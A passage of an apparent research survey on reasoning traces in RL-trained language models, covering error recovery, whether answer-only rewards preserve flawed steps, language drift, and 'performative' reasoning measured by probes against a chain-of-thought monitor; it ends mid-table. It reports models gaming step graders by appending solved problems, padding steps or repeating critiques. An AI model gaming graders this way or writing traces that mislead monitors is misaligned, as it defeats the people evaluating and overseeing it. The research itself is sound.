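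Nearly all the models recovered from nearly all the changes to their reasoning. The main exception was the smallest, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Early changes did more damage than late ones. In one case, the inserted "fact" was that nine times a two-digit number is always 10 less than the number formed by putting a 5 in front of it. The model continued with "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the equation in the problem. Results were similar on science and logic questions. The strongest models kept more than 99% of their accuracy even after up to five wrong steps, inserted one after another with time to reason in between.

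Recovery depended mainly on which model continued the trace. QwQ-32B recovered on 97% of problems when it continued a trace that the 1.5-billion-parameter model had begun. The smaller model recovered on 67% when it continued QwQ-32B's trace, about the same as when it continued its own.

The repairs also lengthened the reasoning. After a wrong step, eight of the nine models wrote 9% to 32% more text than in their original traces. After a Wikipedia paragraph, they wrote at least 53% more, and the smallest model wrote 665% more. The ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote several times as much after every kind of change, even a correct step from another model, so its extra text can't all have been needed for repairs.

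### Does expressing doubt help a model recover?

Von Recum and colleagues consider phrases like "wait" and "let me check" central to recovery. In undisturbed traces, 15% of sentences expressed doubt. That share jumped right after most of the changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. The share was slightly higher in traces that ended with a correct answer.

Their best evidence comes from having another model reword the trace so far while keeping its content, a change that was meant to be harmless. The reworded text contained fewer expressions of doubt, and the reasoning model continued in the same confident style, with doubt in only 8% of its sentences. Seven of the nine models wrote 22% to 62% less than before, and rewording lowered accuracy more consistently than any of the inserted errors did. But rewording changed the whole style of the trace, so the loss of doubt may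 not be the only cause.

They ran a more direct test on the logic questions by adding the word "Wait" after a change. When the change was the opening of an unrelated trace, "Wait" raised the models' recovery rate by 7 to 21 percentage points. When it was a wrong step, the gain was less than one point, but the models already recovered from most wrong steps, so there was little room for improvement. The results suggest that "Wait" can help a model return from a digression, but they give little support to the idea that the word makes it notice an error.

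### Whole wrong solutions are harder to escape

An earlier paper, *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), came to a much less favorable conclusion. The researchers inserted a long piece of unhelpful text at the start of the trace: a complete but wrong solution, a solution to a slightly altered question, a solution to an unrelated question, or empty phrases such as "Let me check that". They tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which solved more than 70% of the questions without the inserted text.

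Every kind of text lowered accuracy, by as much as 92% of its original value. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a wrong solution, or after the full solution to an altered question, raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points, but still to at most about half its normal level.

Larger models were not always better at recovering. When the inserted text was only the first tenth of an unrelated solution, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Yet when asked directly, the large models could identify such text as irrelevant almost perfectly. Yang and colleagues read 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model. In 28 of them, it continued with the unrelated problem. In 29, it stopped to reconsider, but only to check a detail of the wrong problem.

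The two studies share several models, so their disagreement must come largely from the tests. Von Recum and colleagues used problems that every model could solve. They took a trace that had been going well and in most cases altered only one step, leaving the correct beginning as a reference. Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning with a wrong solution from a weaker model. They used questions that the weaker model had failed at least once in five attempts, so these were probably harder. The wrong solutions could also end with a boxed final answer, which models tend to copy.

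*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) reports that every model tested became steadily less accurate as a misleading opening got longer. Accuracy fell much more slowly in models trained with the paper's method, which has them continue from the openings of failed attempts. Another model with about the same overall accuracy but without this training did not share the advantage, so the ability to recover from a wrong start depends partly on what a model is trained on. The training also had a small drawback, which was that the models made less use of a correct opening when given one.

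## Does answer-only training remove wrong steps?

Training removes a wrong step only to the extent that the step makes a right answer less likely, because a model that recovers from a mistake gets the same outcome reward as one that never made it. The padding formula, q(1 − q)(s₁ − s₀), therefore applies to wrong steps too, where s₁ and s₀ are the success rates with and without the step.

Suppose a model is solving 5 − 2x = 11. Subtracting 5 from both sides gives −2x = 6, so x = −3. The model instead drops the minus sign and writes 2x = 6, then makes a second sign error and writes x = −3. The two errors cancel, so the rollout gets full credit.

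The more often the model restores a dropped sign, the less training discourages dropping it. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time when it keeps the sign. If it restores a dropped sign in only 10% of cases, dropping it lowers the success rate by 80 percentage points, and training strongly discourages it. If it restores the sign in 90% of cases, the success rates are equal and training doesn't discourage dropping it at all. Training can also teach the model to restore the sign, because after 2x = 6 only another wrong step leads to the right answer, so the reward favors that step.

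Answer-only training can similarly leave guessing in place. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines models that answer science questions using shortcuts, such as guessing a result and then verifying it. It conjectures that RLVR encourages this because a correct guess earns the same reward as a derived answer, while giving up earns none. The paper does not test this conjecture with a training experiment.

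### Maze traces before and after GRPO

The maze models allow a direct test, because a program can check every step of their traces. Valmeekam and colleagues took the models they had trained on correct search traces and trained them further with GRPO on 10,000 new mazes, with 16 rollouts per maze. The table shows results for two models. Trace validity is the share of correct paths that came with a valid trace, and the last two columns show that share multiplied by accuracy.

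| Model, test mazes | Accuracy | Trace validity | Right and valid, before | Right and valid, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walls, Wilson | 40.8% → 63.7% | 89.0% → 52.1% | 36.3% | 33.2% |
| Random walls, random walls | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% | 45.6% | 38.7% |
| Wilson, Wilson | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% | 77.6% | 88.0% |
| Wilson, depth-first | 54.0% → 62.4% | 87.4% → 92.9% | 47.2% | 58.0% |

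The model trained on random-wall mazes gained accuracy only by producing more correct paths with invalid traces. On random-wall mazes, these rose from about 11% to 50% of all responses, while correct paths with valid traces became rarer. For the model trained on Wilson mazes, trace validity stayed near 98% on Wilson mazes and rose on depth-first mazes.

One possible reason is the shape of the mazes. A Wilson maze has no loops, so only one route leads to the goal. Mazes with random walls can have several, and Valmeekam and colleagues accepted any legal path, not just the shortest. A faulty search is therefore more likely to end in an acceptable path. The errors fit this account. Averaged over all five types of test maze, the random-wall model's malformed traces fell from 31% to 22% of responses, but traces that broke the rules of the search by closing a cell missing from the open list rose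 from 18% to 40%.

Loops can't be the whole explanation, because validity also fell in the models trained only on Wilson mazes with a mix of correct and swapped traces. The table shows their results on Wilson mazes.

| Swapped training traces | Accuracy | Trace validity |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 64.7% → 82.5% | 84.9% → 91.9% |
| 50% | 61.8% → 87.9% | 81.2% → 73.6% |
| 75% | 60.0% → 91.2% | 30.3% → 13.2% |

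In both tables, validity on the type of maze used in training rose where at most 15% of the right paths had invalid traces at the start, and fell where at least 19% did. GRPO can reinforce invalid traces only if some of them lead to right paths, so having more of these may explain why validity fell. Five training runs are too few to establish a threshold, and the models differ in other ways. For models trained only on swapped traces, GRPO raised accuracy to between 98% and 100% on their own type of maze, but validity stayed at zero because the rollouts contained no valid traces to reinforce.

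### Does the answer depend on the trace?

No such checker exists for ordinary prose, so Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues instead measured whether the model's answer depends on its trace and whether a reader could get the answer from the trace alone (*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, 2026).

The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) uses forced answering. For a trace of T tokens, let p_k be the probability that the model gives its eventual answer after only the first k tokens, and p_T the probability after the full trace. Then

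$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

Bernoulli(p) is a yes-or-no outcome with probability p of yes. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If a model would give its answer with 90% probability from the start and 95% at the end, CIR is below 0.01. If the probability is 10% for the first half of the trace and 95% afterwards, CIR is about 0.31.

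CIR also depends on where the padding is. If the model in the second example doubles the length of its trace by adding needless checks at the end, CIR falls to about 0.16, although the useful part hasn't changed. If it adds the same amount of useless text at the beginning instead, CIR rises to about 0.47.

To measure the sufficiency of reasoning (SR), a program first removes the stated answer from the trace. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, then answers twice, once from the question and trace together and once from the trace alone. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. A trace can score 1 even if it is missing steps or clearly points to a wrong answer. Neither measure tests whether the steps are correct.

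Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model already tuned to follow instructions, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program generates and scores. During training, CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 of the 40 tasks. Tasks with higher scores at the start tended to have higher scores at the end, and the rank correlation was stronger for SR (0.62) than for CIR (0.40).

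SR and CIR both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Across all tasks, accuracy gains correlated with gains in SR but not significantly with CIR. On advanced geometry problems, the model learned to write out slopes, line equations and the final intersection. On a task that requires applying a list of operations to a matrix, accuracy rose while the traces shrank to a vague plan or a partial restatement of the instructions.

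Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could learn many of these tasks without reasoning. To test this, they repeated the training with a prompt that made the model answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, final accuracy averaged 5.3 points lower with reasoning than without it. On the other tasks, it was 18 points higher with reasoning.

This is strong evidence for the padding formula's neutral case. When the trace doesn't affect the answer, the outcome reward is the same for good and bad traces, so training doesn't remove the bad ones. It is weaker evidence about competition mathematics, where a model can rarely answer immediately. The experiments also used models of at most 7 billion parameters on tasks with short traces.

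### The case that answer-only training favors correct reasoning

The opposing position comes from Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Let α be the chance of a right answer after a correct trace, β the chance after an incorrect one, and p the share of correct traces. In a large group of rollouts whose scores have standard deviation σ, the average advantages under GRPO are

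$$\text{correct: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{incorrect: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

If α > β, correct traces have a positive average advantage and incorrect ones a negative one. Wen and colleagues therefore conclude that GRPO steadily makes correct traces more common. They concede that α may not exceed β, for instance when a pretraining bias happens to produce right answers, and that training could then reinforce wrong reasoning.

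This is the padding formula with correct reasoning in place of padding, apart from the factor 1/σ. The formula assumes a single choice between two options, but a trace can be incorrect in many ways. Suppose there are three kinds of trace, each with its own parameter θ and a probability proportional to e^θ. The table shows one small update, without dividing by σ.

| Kind of trace | Share | Success rate | Advantage | Change in share, per unit of update |
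|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 95% | +0.125 | −0.002 |
| Flawed, usually right | 70% | 90% | +0.075 | +0.013 |
| Flawed, usually wrong | 10% | 5% | −0.775 | −0.011 |

Here α is 95% and β is about 79%, so the assumption holds, but correct traces still become slightly rarer. The common flawed traces gain the probability that the failing ones lose. Once the failing traces have almost disappeared, average success passes 90% and training starts to lower the probability of the remaining flawed traces, but only weakly.

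The random-wall maze model seems to be a real case of this. Going by the reported totals across the five types of test maze, about 97% of valid traces led to a correct path before GRPO, compared with about 10% of invalid ones. Even so, the share of valid traces fell from 40% to 33% after GRPO.

Wen and colleagues' experiments address a dispute about Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K responses is right. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) used this measure to test whether RLVR lets models solve new problems. Trained models did better when K was small, but their base models matched or overtook them when K was large. This suggested that training only makes models more likely to produce solutions they could already find. The paper also warns that lucky guesses matter more as K grows.

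Wen and colleagues therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. If D of G responses to a question meet this standard, then

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}$$

Pass@K uses the same formula, with the number of right answers in place of D. If 8 of 64 responses have the right answer but only one of them gets there by correct reasoning, Pass@8 is 68% and CoT-Pass@8 is 12.5%.

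They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, a variant of GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 judged each trace several times. The base model caught up on Pass@K as K increased. But the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024, even when a trace had to pass every judgement. Its advantage was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, because the base model soon found correct solutions too. It had no advantage on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

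However, CoT-Pass@K can rise without training removing flaws. Suppose accuracy rises from 20% to 60%, and 30% of right answers have flawed reasoning both before and after training. Responses with a right answer and correct reasoning then rise from 14% to 42% of the total, so CoT-Pass@1 triples, but right answers with flawed reasoning also triple, from 6% to 18%. Testing whether training selects against flaws requires measuring the share of right answers that have correct reasoning.

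Wen and colleagues also tracked this share while repeating the DAPO training. It rose from the first steps on both easy and hard questions, which better supports their position, but they describe the improvement as slow. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy training questions correctly almost every time, yet a substantial fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found no improvement when they trained a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the same kind of data and used a different judge. The share of flawed rollouts stayed near 30% while accuracy rose.

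Both measurements depend on a language model's judgement, which Wen and colleagues list as a limitation. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) explains why this matters. It used language models to classify errors in GSM8K solutions before and after RLVR, and found that the traces became more coherent, especially on problems the model newly got right. But a solution can be wrong as a whole even if each step follows smoothly from the last, so the paper does not treat greater coherence as greater validity.

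Researchers also still disagree about Pass@K. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, agree that when answers are numbers, success in a very large number of attempts can reflect chance. They propose counting a problem as solved only if a set share of the responses is right, which penalizes guessing without judging the traces. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that the losses can be real, because training can steer a model away from rare correct solutions it had before. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RLVR improves what a model writes without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

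### Language drift

A trace can also become hard to read without being wrong. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) studies language drift, in which reasoning traces develop unusual or apparently nonsensical language. The paper defines drift as the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from human language to the model's, which grows when the model gives low probability to text that people would write.

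Sullivan and Koller prove that RLVR with an outcome reward allows a model's reasoning traces to drift without limit, because the model can change them in any way that leaves the answers the same. Supervised fine-tuning limits drift because it ties the traces to a fixed set of examples. The proofs establish what each kind of training permits, and Sullivan and Koller stress that allowing drift is not the same as causing it.

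Another theorem states that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach. The paper takes this to mean that keeping traces readable may reduce performance. The theorem doesn't establish that, because the paper's definition of drift covers answers as well as traces. A model with perfectly clear traces and no wrong answers would still have unlimited drift, since people sometimes answer wrongly. The paper acknowledges that the drift in the theorem can come entirely from the answers, but argues that right answers after humanlike wrong traces would show that the traces' meaning had changed. However, the model could instead reach right answers by writing more of the correct traces that people rarely produce.

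Their experiments are more informative about readability. They trained three small base models on GSM8K, using either RLVR or fine-tuning on worked solutions, with five runs of each. Three other small models then read increasing portions of each trace, without the question, and predicted the trace's final answer. The last column compares how well they did on the two kinds of trace, over all portions. A negative number means RLVR traces were harder to follow.

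| Model | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, fine-tuning | Readability, RLVR minus fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The differences were similar when Sullivan and Koller compared versions of each model with about the same accuracy. They attribute the differences to Qwen already being able to solve most of the problems it solved after training. Before training, it often gave the right answer and then spoiled it by continuing with another question, so RLVR mainly had to teach it to stop. Llama and Gemma had to discover new behavior, which brought new language with it. Separate runs of the same model also became less alike. For Llama and Gemma, models trained with RLVR understood one another's traces less well than fine-tuned ones did.

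However, fine-tuning supplied clear worked solutions, so the difference may arise because it made traces more readable, not because RLVR made them less so. The evidence also comes from three small models and one dataset, and no experiment tests the claimed downside of limiting drift. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose in which removing illegible passages from the traces of frontier models considerably reduced performance. Such passages can evidently help the model, and an outcome reward would favor them when they do.

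### Example traces and rewards for relying on them

A little imitation training before reinforcement learning can improve the traces that reinforcement learning selects from. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which CIR and SR had ended near zero. They fine-tuned the model on a few traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, with the answers removed, and then trained it with the usual outcome reward.

| Example traces | Final CIR | Final SR |
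|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Final accuracy was about 30% without examples and roughly 50% to 63% with the larger example sets. Someone has to supply good traces, usually from a stronger model, and the student also copies the habits in them. Better scores also don't guarantee correct steps. In the paper's example of an improved trace, the model crops the matrix row "5 5 8" to "5 8" and then writes it in the result as "5 5".

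Yu and colleagues also tried adding SR or CIR to the outcome reward, which requires no example traces. Rewarding either one generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate SR by repeating the question in the trace, so that the reader no longer needs the original. The gains remained when they used a stricter version of SR that removes paraphrases of the question. The added rewards didn't reliably improve accuracy on tasks where it had started near zero, because they contain no information about how to solve the task. They also require more computation during training. SR requires two answers from another model for each rollout, and CIR requires a forced answer at each of several points in the trace.

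An outside test was less favorable to CIR. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on 100 problems from each of five other kinds. The untrained model solved 37.0% of the new problems. Training raised this to 41.8% with the outcome reward alone and 43.8% with SR added, but lowered it to 34.2% with CIR added. According to *CRoS*, rewards based on cutting or corrupting a trace can make it less informative and discourage self-correction. The formula for CIR suggests how this could happen. A model scores higher when the answer stays hard to guess until late in the trace, so it could raise its score by adding useless text before the decisive step.

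*CRoS* proposes shuffling the steps instead of removing any. A frozen copy of the original model measures how much less likely the answer becomes when the same steps appear in random order. Among the correct rollouts for a question, those with a larger drop get a higher reward. CRoS scored 46.8% on the new puzzles, five points above the outcome reward, but a lead of that size on 500 problems is not conclusive. On new problems of the two trained kinds, at the same difficulty, the two methods tied at 34.5%. CRoS still doesn't check whether the steps are correct, because a wrong derivation can depend on the order of its steps as much as a correct one.

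### Penalizing flawed solutions

Ding and colleagues penalize the flaws directly. They used a separate model, Qwen3-32B, to judge rollouts with correct answers from three models, and it flagged flaws such as guessed answers or skipped arguments in 20% to 40% of them. Flawed rollouts were most common on problems that a model was only beginning to solve. When they treated flawed rollouts as failures from the start, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up better.

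FAPO is a compromise whose treatment of flawed reasoning changes during training. A right answer with sound reasoning scores 1, a right answer with flawed reasoning scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −1. If a is the share of sound rollouts in a group and b the share of wrong ones, the mean score is a − b. A flawed rollout therefore scores above the mean while wrong rollouts outnumber sound ones, and below it once sound rollouts outnumber wrong ones. For example, it scores 0.375 above the mean in a group of eight with one sound, three flawed and four wrong rollouts, and 0.375 below the mean when the group has four sound, three flawed and one wrong.

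Ding and colleagues needed to detect flaws quickly, so they trained a 4-billion-parameter grader to find the first wrong step in a solution. The table compares Qwen2.5-32B after training with and without the penalty.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without → with | Flawed share, by model judge | Flawed among 20 right answers, by human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% → 42.4% | 15.5% → 7.1% | 4 → 2 |
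| AIME 2025 | 29.5% → 33.5% | 10.9% → 1.7% | 1 → 0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% → 53.1% | 45.7% → 42.0% | 10 → 7 |

The model judge, Qwen3-32B, had also labeled the grader's training data, so its verdicts partly measure whether the trained model learned to satisfy the grader. The human check avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion, but it is very small. Flaws remained common on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where a guess has a fair chance of being right.

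The penalty added less than 20% to the training time. Responses became shorter, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the model relying less on correcting its own mistakes. They welcome this, and regard a right answer that depends heavily on long self-correction as a kind of flawed success. But a model that learns to avoid visible corrections may lose a useful ability on harder problems, and they didn't test for that.

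Grading whole proofs is a more thorough remedy. When the task is to prove a statement, the proof is the answer, so the model gets no reward if a step is wrong, even when the conclusion is true. A program can grade the proof if the model writes it in a formal language. Formal grading limits training to problems that someone has stated formally, and the reward still doesn't depend on what the model writes before the proof. A person or another model has to grade proofs written in ordinary prose.

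### How models game a grader of steps

A model that grades reasoning makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning trains the graded model to exploit them. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes three examples. In one, the grader scored the whole response and there was no format rule. The model being trained failed to solve its problem, then appended a different, already solved problem, and the grader gave it full marks.

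When the reward gave 40% of its weight to the average score of the steps and 60% to the overall verdict, the number of steps kept growing. A failed solution with three good steps out of four gets 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. Adding six trivially correct steps makes it nine out of ten, which raises the reward to 0.36. Grading steps can therefore train a model to pad its reasoning, whereas an outcome reward just doesn't penalize padding. With another reward that had no penalty on the steps, the model put its whole solution into a single step.

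Ding and colleagues found a subtler form of this problem when they rewarded a model for the proportion of steps before the first error. The model learned to leave out uncertain steps. Accuracy rose faster than usual at first and then stalled, and the traces had more gaps. FAPO gives less opportunity for this because it applies a single penalty to a flawed solution, so no extra step can earn partial credit.

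*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports the same problem in a model that learned to write critiques like those of human reviewers. When the reward counted how many of the human reviewers' points a critique covered, the model wrote far too many points. A reward that also penalized irrelevant points worked for longer, but late in training the model began to repeat identical critiques. Responses became excessively long, and the critique score rose while the final judgement score fell. The developers then told the grader to check for repeated arguments before comparing anything else.

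## Is the extra text deliberation or performance?

Text that a model writes to satisfy a grader is a performance in a fairly literal sense. Researchers also call reasoning traces performative when training didn't score the reasoning, and in those cases they use the word for three different claims.

The weakest claim is that the model had settled on its answer before the text ended. To establish this, researchers have to get the answer from an unfinished trace and show that it stays the same from then on. A second claim is that the text imitates the look of thinking, so that "wait, let me reconsider" appears even when the model's answer is not in doubt. To test this, researchers have to compare the wording at a given point in the trace with the model's internal state at that point. The third claim is that the text is written for a reader. To support it, researchers would need evidence that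 the trace changes with its audience, for instance when the prompt mentions a monitor.

Reasoning is performative if it reads as though the question were open when the model's answer is already fixed. This description combines the first two claims and doesn't require the third.

### Three ways to find the answer early

In *Reasoning Theater*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Boppana, Ma and colleagues compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer, right or wrong, from an unfinished trace. They used traces from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, which usually take several steps.

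The first method was a probe, a small classifier whose input is the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Probes that used a single token's activations did little better than chance, but probes that learned which tokens of the unfinished trace to weight most heavily worked much better. Boppana and colleagues trained these on MMLU traces cut off at random points and tested them on 528 other MMLU questions and 157 from GPQA-Diamond.

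The second method was forced answering. The third used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a monitor. It read the unfinished trace and named the option the reasoning model had committed to. The monitor could reply "N/A" if the text did not reveal one, which was meant to discourage it from solving the question itself.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted the answer accurately from the start of the trace, and the monitor matched their accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

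Boppana and colleagues defined a performativity rate to measure the difference. They fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the trace and measured its slope at 5% intervals. The rate is the average difference between the slope for the probe, or for forced answering, and the slope for the monitor.

| Model and benchmark | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
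| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

If position in the trace runs from 0 to 1 and the gap between the probe's accuracy and the monitor's narrows throughout, the rate equals the total narrowing. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 98% and the monitor's from 38% to 98%. The gap shrinks from 42 points to 0, so the rate is 0.42, about the value for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond means that the probe and the monitor improved at almost the same pace. The rate would be zero even if the monitor stayed 40 points behind throughout, so it is only meaningful alongside the accuracy curves. Difficulty made less difference for GPT-OSS, whose rate on GPQA-Diamond was about half its rate on MMLU.

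Within the DeepSeek-R1 family, probes could predict the answers to MMLU questions earlier in the traces of larger models. For the distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. This may be because smaller models have to work out answers that larger models can recall.

On an MMLU question about what people meant by the term "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident in DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer from the first step. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, and the probe's confidence did not change.

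These results are good evidence for the claim about timing on easy questions, but they don't show that the text conceals anything. A person who recognizes the right option at once and then checks the others would produce the same gap between probe and monitor.

### Backtracking as a sign of uncertainty

If expressions of doubt were pure imitation, they should be about as common when the model's confidence in its answer is high as when it is low. Boppana and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces. They had Gemini mark the steps that showed reconsideration, a sudden realization or backtracking. They classed 215 of the 522 traces as highly confident because the probe stayed at 90% or above throughout.

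| Steps per 100 | Highly confident traces | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Realization | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Backtracking | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 | 4.5 |

Such steps were more than twice as common in the less confident traces, so they carry information about the model's uncertainty. But the highly confident traces, which by definition contain no large shift in the probe's prediction, still have two such steps per hundred. These numbers don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts. The steps in the highly confident traces are the best candidates for imitation.

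It is also unclear whether a given expression of doubt coincides with a change inside the model. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after the probe's prediction shifted by 20 percentage points as in other stretches. The pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the doubts tended to come before the shifts, and the results varied with the window size and the threshold.

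*Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) reports a similar failure with forced answers. It compared traces written with and without a hint to the answer in the prompt. The original hypothesis was that honest reasoning would revise earlier guesses, so the forced answers would sometimes move away from the final one. This measure scored 0.52 at telling the two kinds of trace apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A more useful signal was how much reasoning the model needed before its forced answers matched its final one.

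Backtracking is therefore moderate evidence that the model found a question difficult, and weak evidence that it changed its mind at that particular step.

### When answers settle, and which steps matter

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* describes forcing an answer before the first sentence of a trace and again after every sentence. For Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in only 32% of queries, and after the last change the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. Both figures appear to leave out brief changes, by counting a new answer only once it has lasted for several sentences. The averages also combine four very different tasks:

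| Task (Qwen3-4B) | Queries with a lasting change | Tokens after the last change | Share of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 33.0% | 867 | 43% |
| Numerical answer | 76.5% | 1,193 | 52% |
| Writing a search query | 37.0% | 107 | 45% |
| Choosing a tool | 1.2% | 856 | 57% |

The model almost never changed its choice of tool, but it changed its answer on three quarters of the problems with numerical answers. The overall figure of 32% therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Leaving out brief changes can also make an answer look settled too early. If a new answer must last for three sentences to count, a change in the second-to-last sentence is never counted. Still, models can also write a lot after the last change on harder questions. On three harder benchmarks, including AIME 2026, between 32% and 67% of the tokens came after that point.

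Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied nine models on seven benchmarks without forcing an answer. They used the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into probabilities for the next token, as if that layer were the last. They treated the model as committed at a step if the correct answer had a probability above 30%, and checked whether that answer had appeared in the text so far. Commitment and the answer's appearance in the text agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, ranging from 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on the planning benchmark ProsQA to 92% for a distilled model on MMLU-Pro.

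Li and colleagues sorted 168,302 mismatches into overlapping categories and labeled 58.0% of them confabulated steps, where the two signals disagree but the answer's probability hardly changes. They interpret these steps as plausible text that the model writes after it has settled on an answer. But the definition also fits steps that aren't performance, where the text already contains the answer but the logit lens gives it a low probability. A separate category, for answers that the logit lens detects at least two steps before they appear in the text, accounts for only 1.4% of the mismatches, and 85% of the confabulated steps occurred without it. The 58.0% is therefore not the share of text written after an early decision.

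Their experiments on the text itself are more convincing. Replacing confabulated steps with other text changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance, while replacing neighboring or random steps lowered accuracy more. Cutting the trace at a confabulated step gave an accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random one. The second result is harder to interpret because confabulated steps may come later in the trace, when the model has done more of the reasoning.

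Li and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 models with versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model had a higher share of confabulated steps at 7 billion parameters (57.9% versus 53.0%) but a lower share at 32 billion (37.4% versus 57.6%), so imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces did not consistently increase confabulation.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) forced an answer after each sentence of a reasoning trace and recorded the model's confidence in that answer. It included only traces that had raised the model's confidence substantially by the end, and it left out every trace where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, so easy questions can't explain the results. In GPT-OSS-20B's traces, confidence usually jumped in a single sentence, and the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The jump's position depended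 mainly on the model. It came after 13% to 23% of the tokens for a Gemma 4 model and after 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS-20B.

Scalena and colleagues tested which part of the text mattered by changing numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on AIME 2025 and forcing a new answer. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the jump and changed numbers there. In the other, they kept the full trace and changed numbers only after the jump.

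| Share of numbers changed | Same answer, changes before the jump | Same answer, changes after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly mattered more. Scalena and colleagues call the later text epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effect on the answer, but that is too strong, because corrupting it can change the answer in 28% of traces. Some of those changes could come from the model copying a corrupted result near the end. The comparison also makes the answer easier to preserve when the later text is corrupted, because only then is a complete, correct derivation left in place.

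In many traces, the model made confident guesses before the jump and later gave them up. These traces were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer (688 tokens against 306). A single trace can therefore contain real deliberation followed by a long stretch that changes little. The wording does not reliably show where the deliberation ends, because sentences that express doubt or recheck the answer were also common after the jump.

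### Does length track difficulty?

If the extra text were deliberation, harder problems should get more of it. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this with their maze models, measuring the difficulty of a maze by the number of operations that the A* search needs. They compared the length of the A* record with the length of the trace that the model wrote. For the model trained on Wilson mazes, the results were:

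| Test mazes | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson (as in training) | 0.40 | 0.98 |
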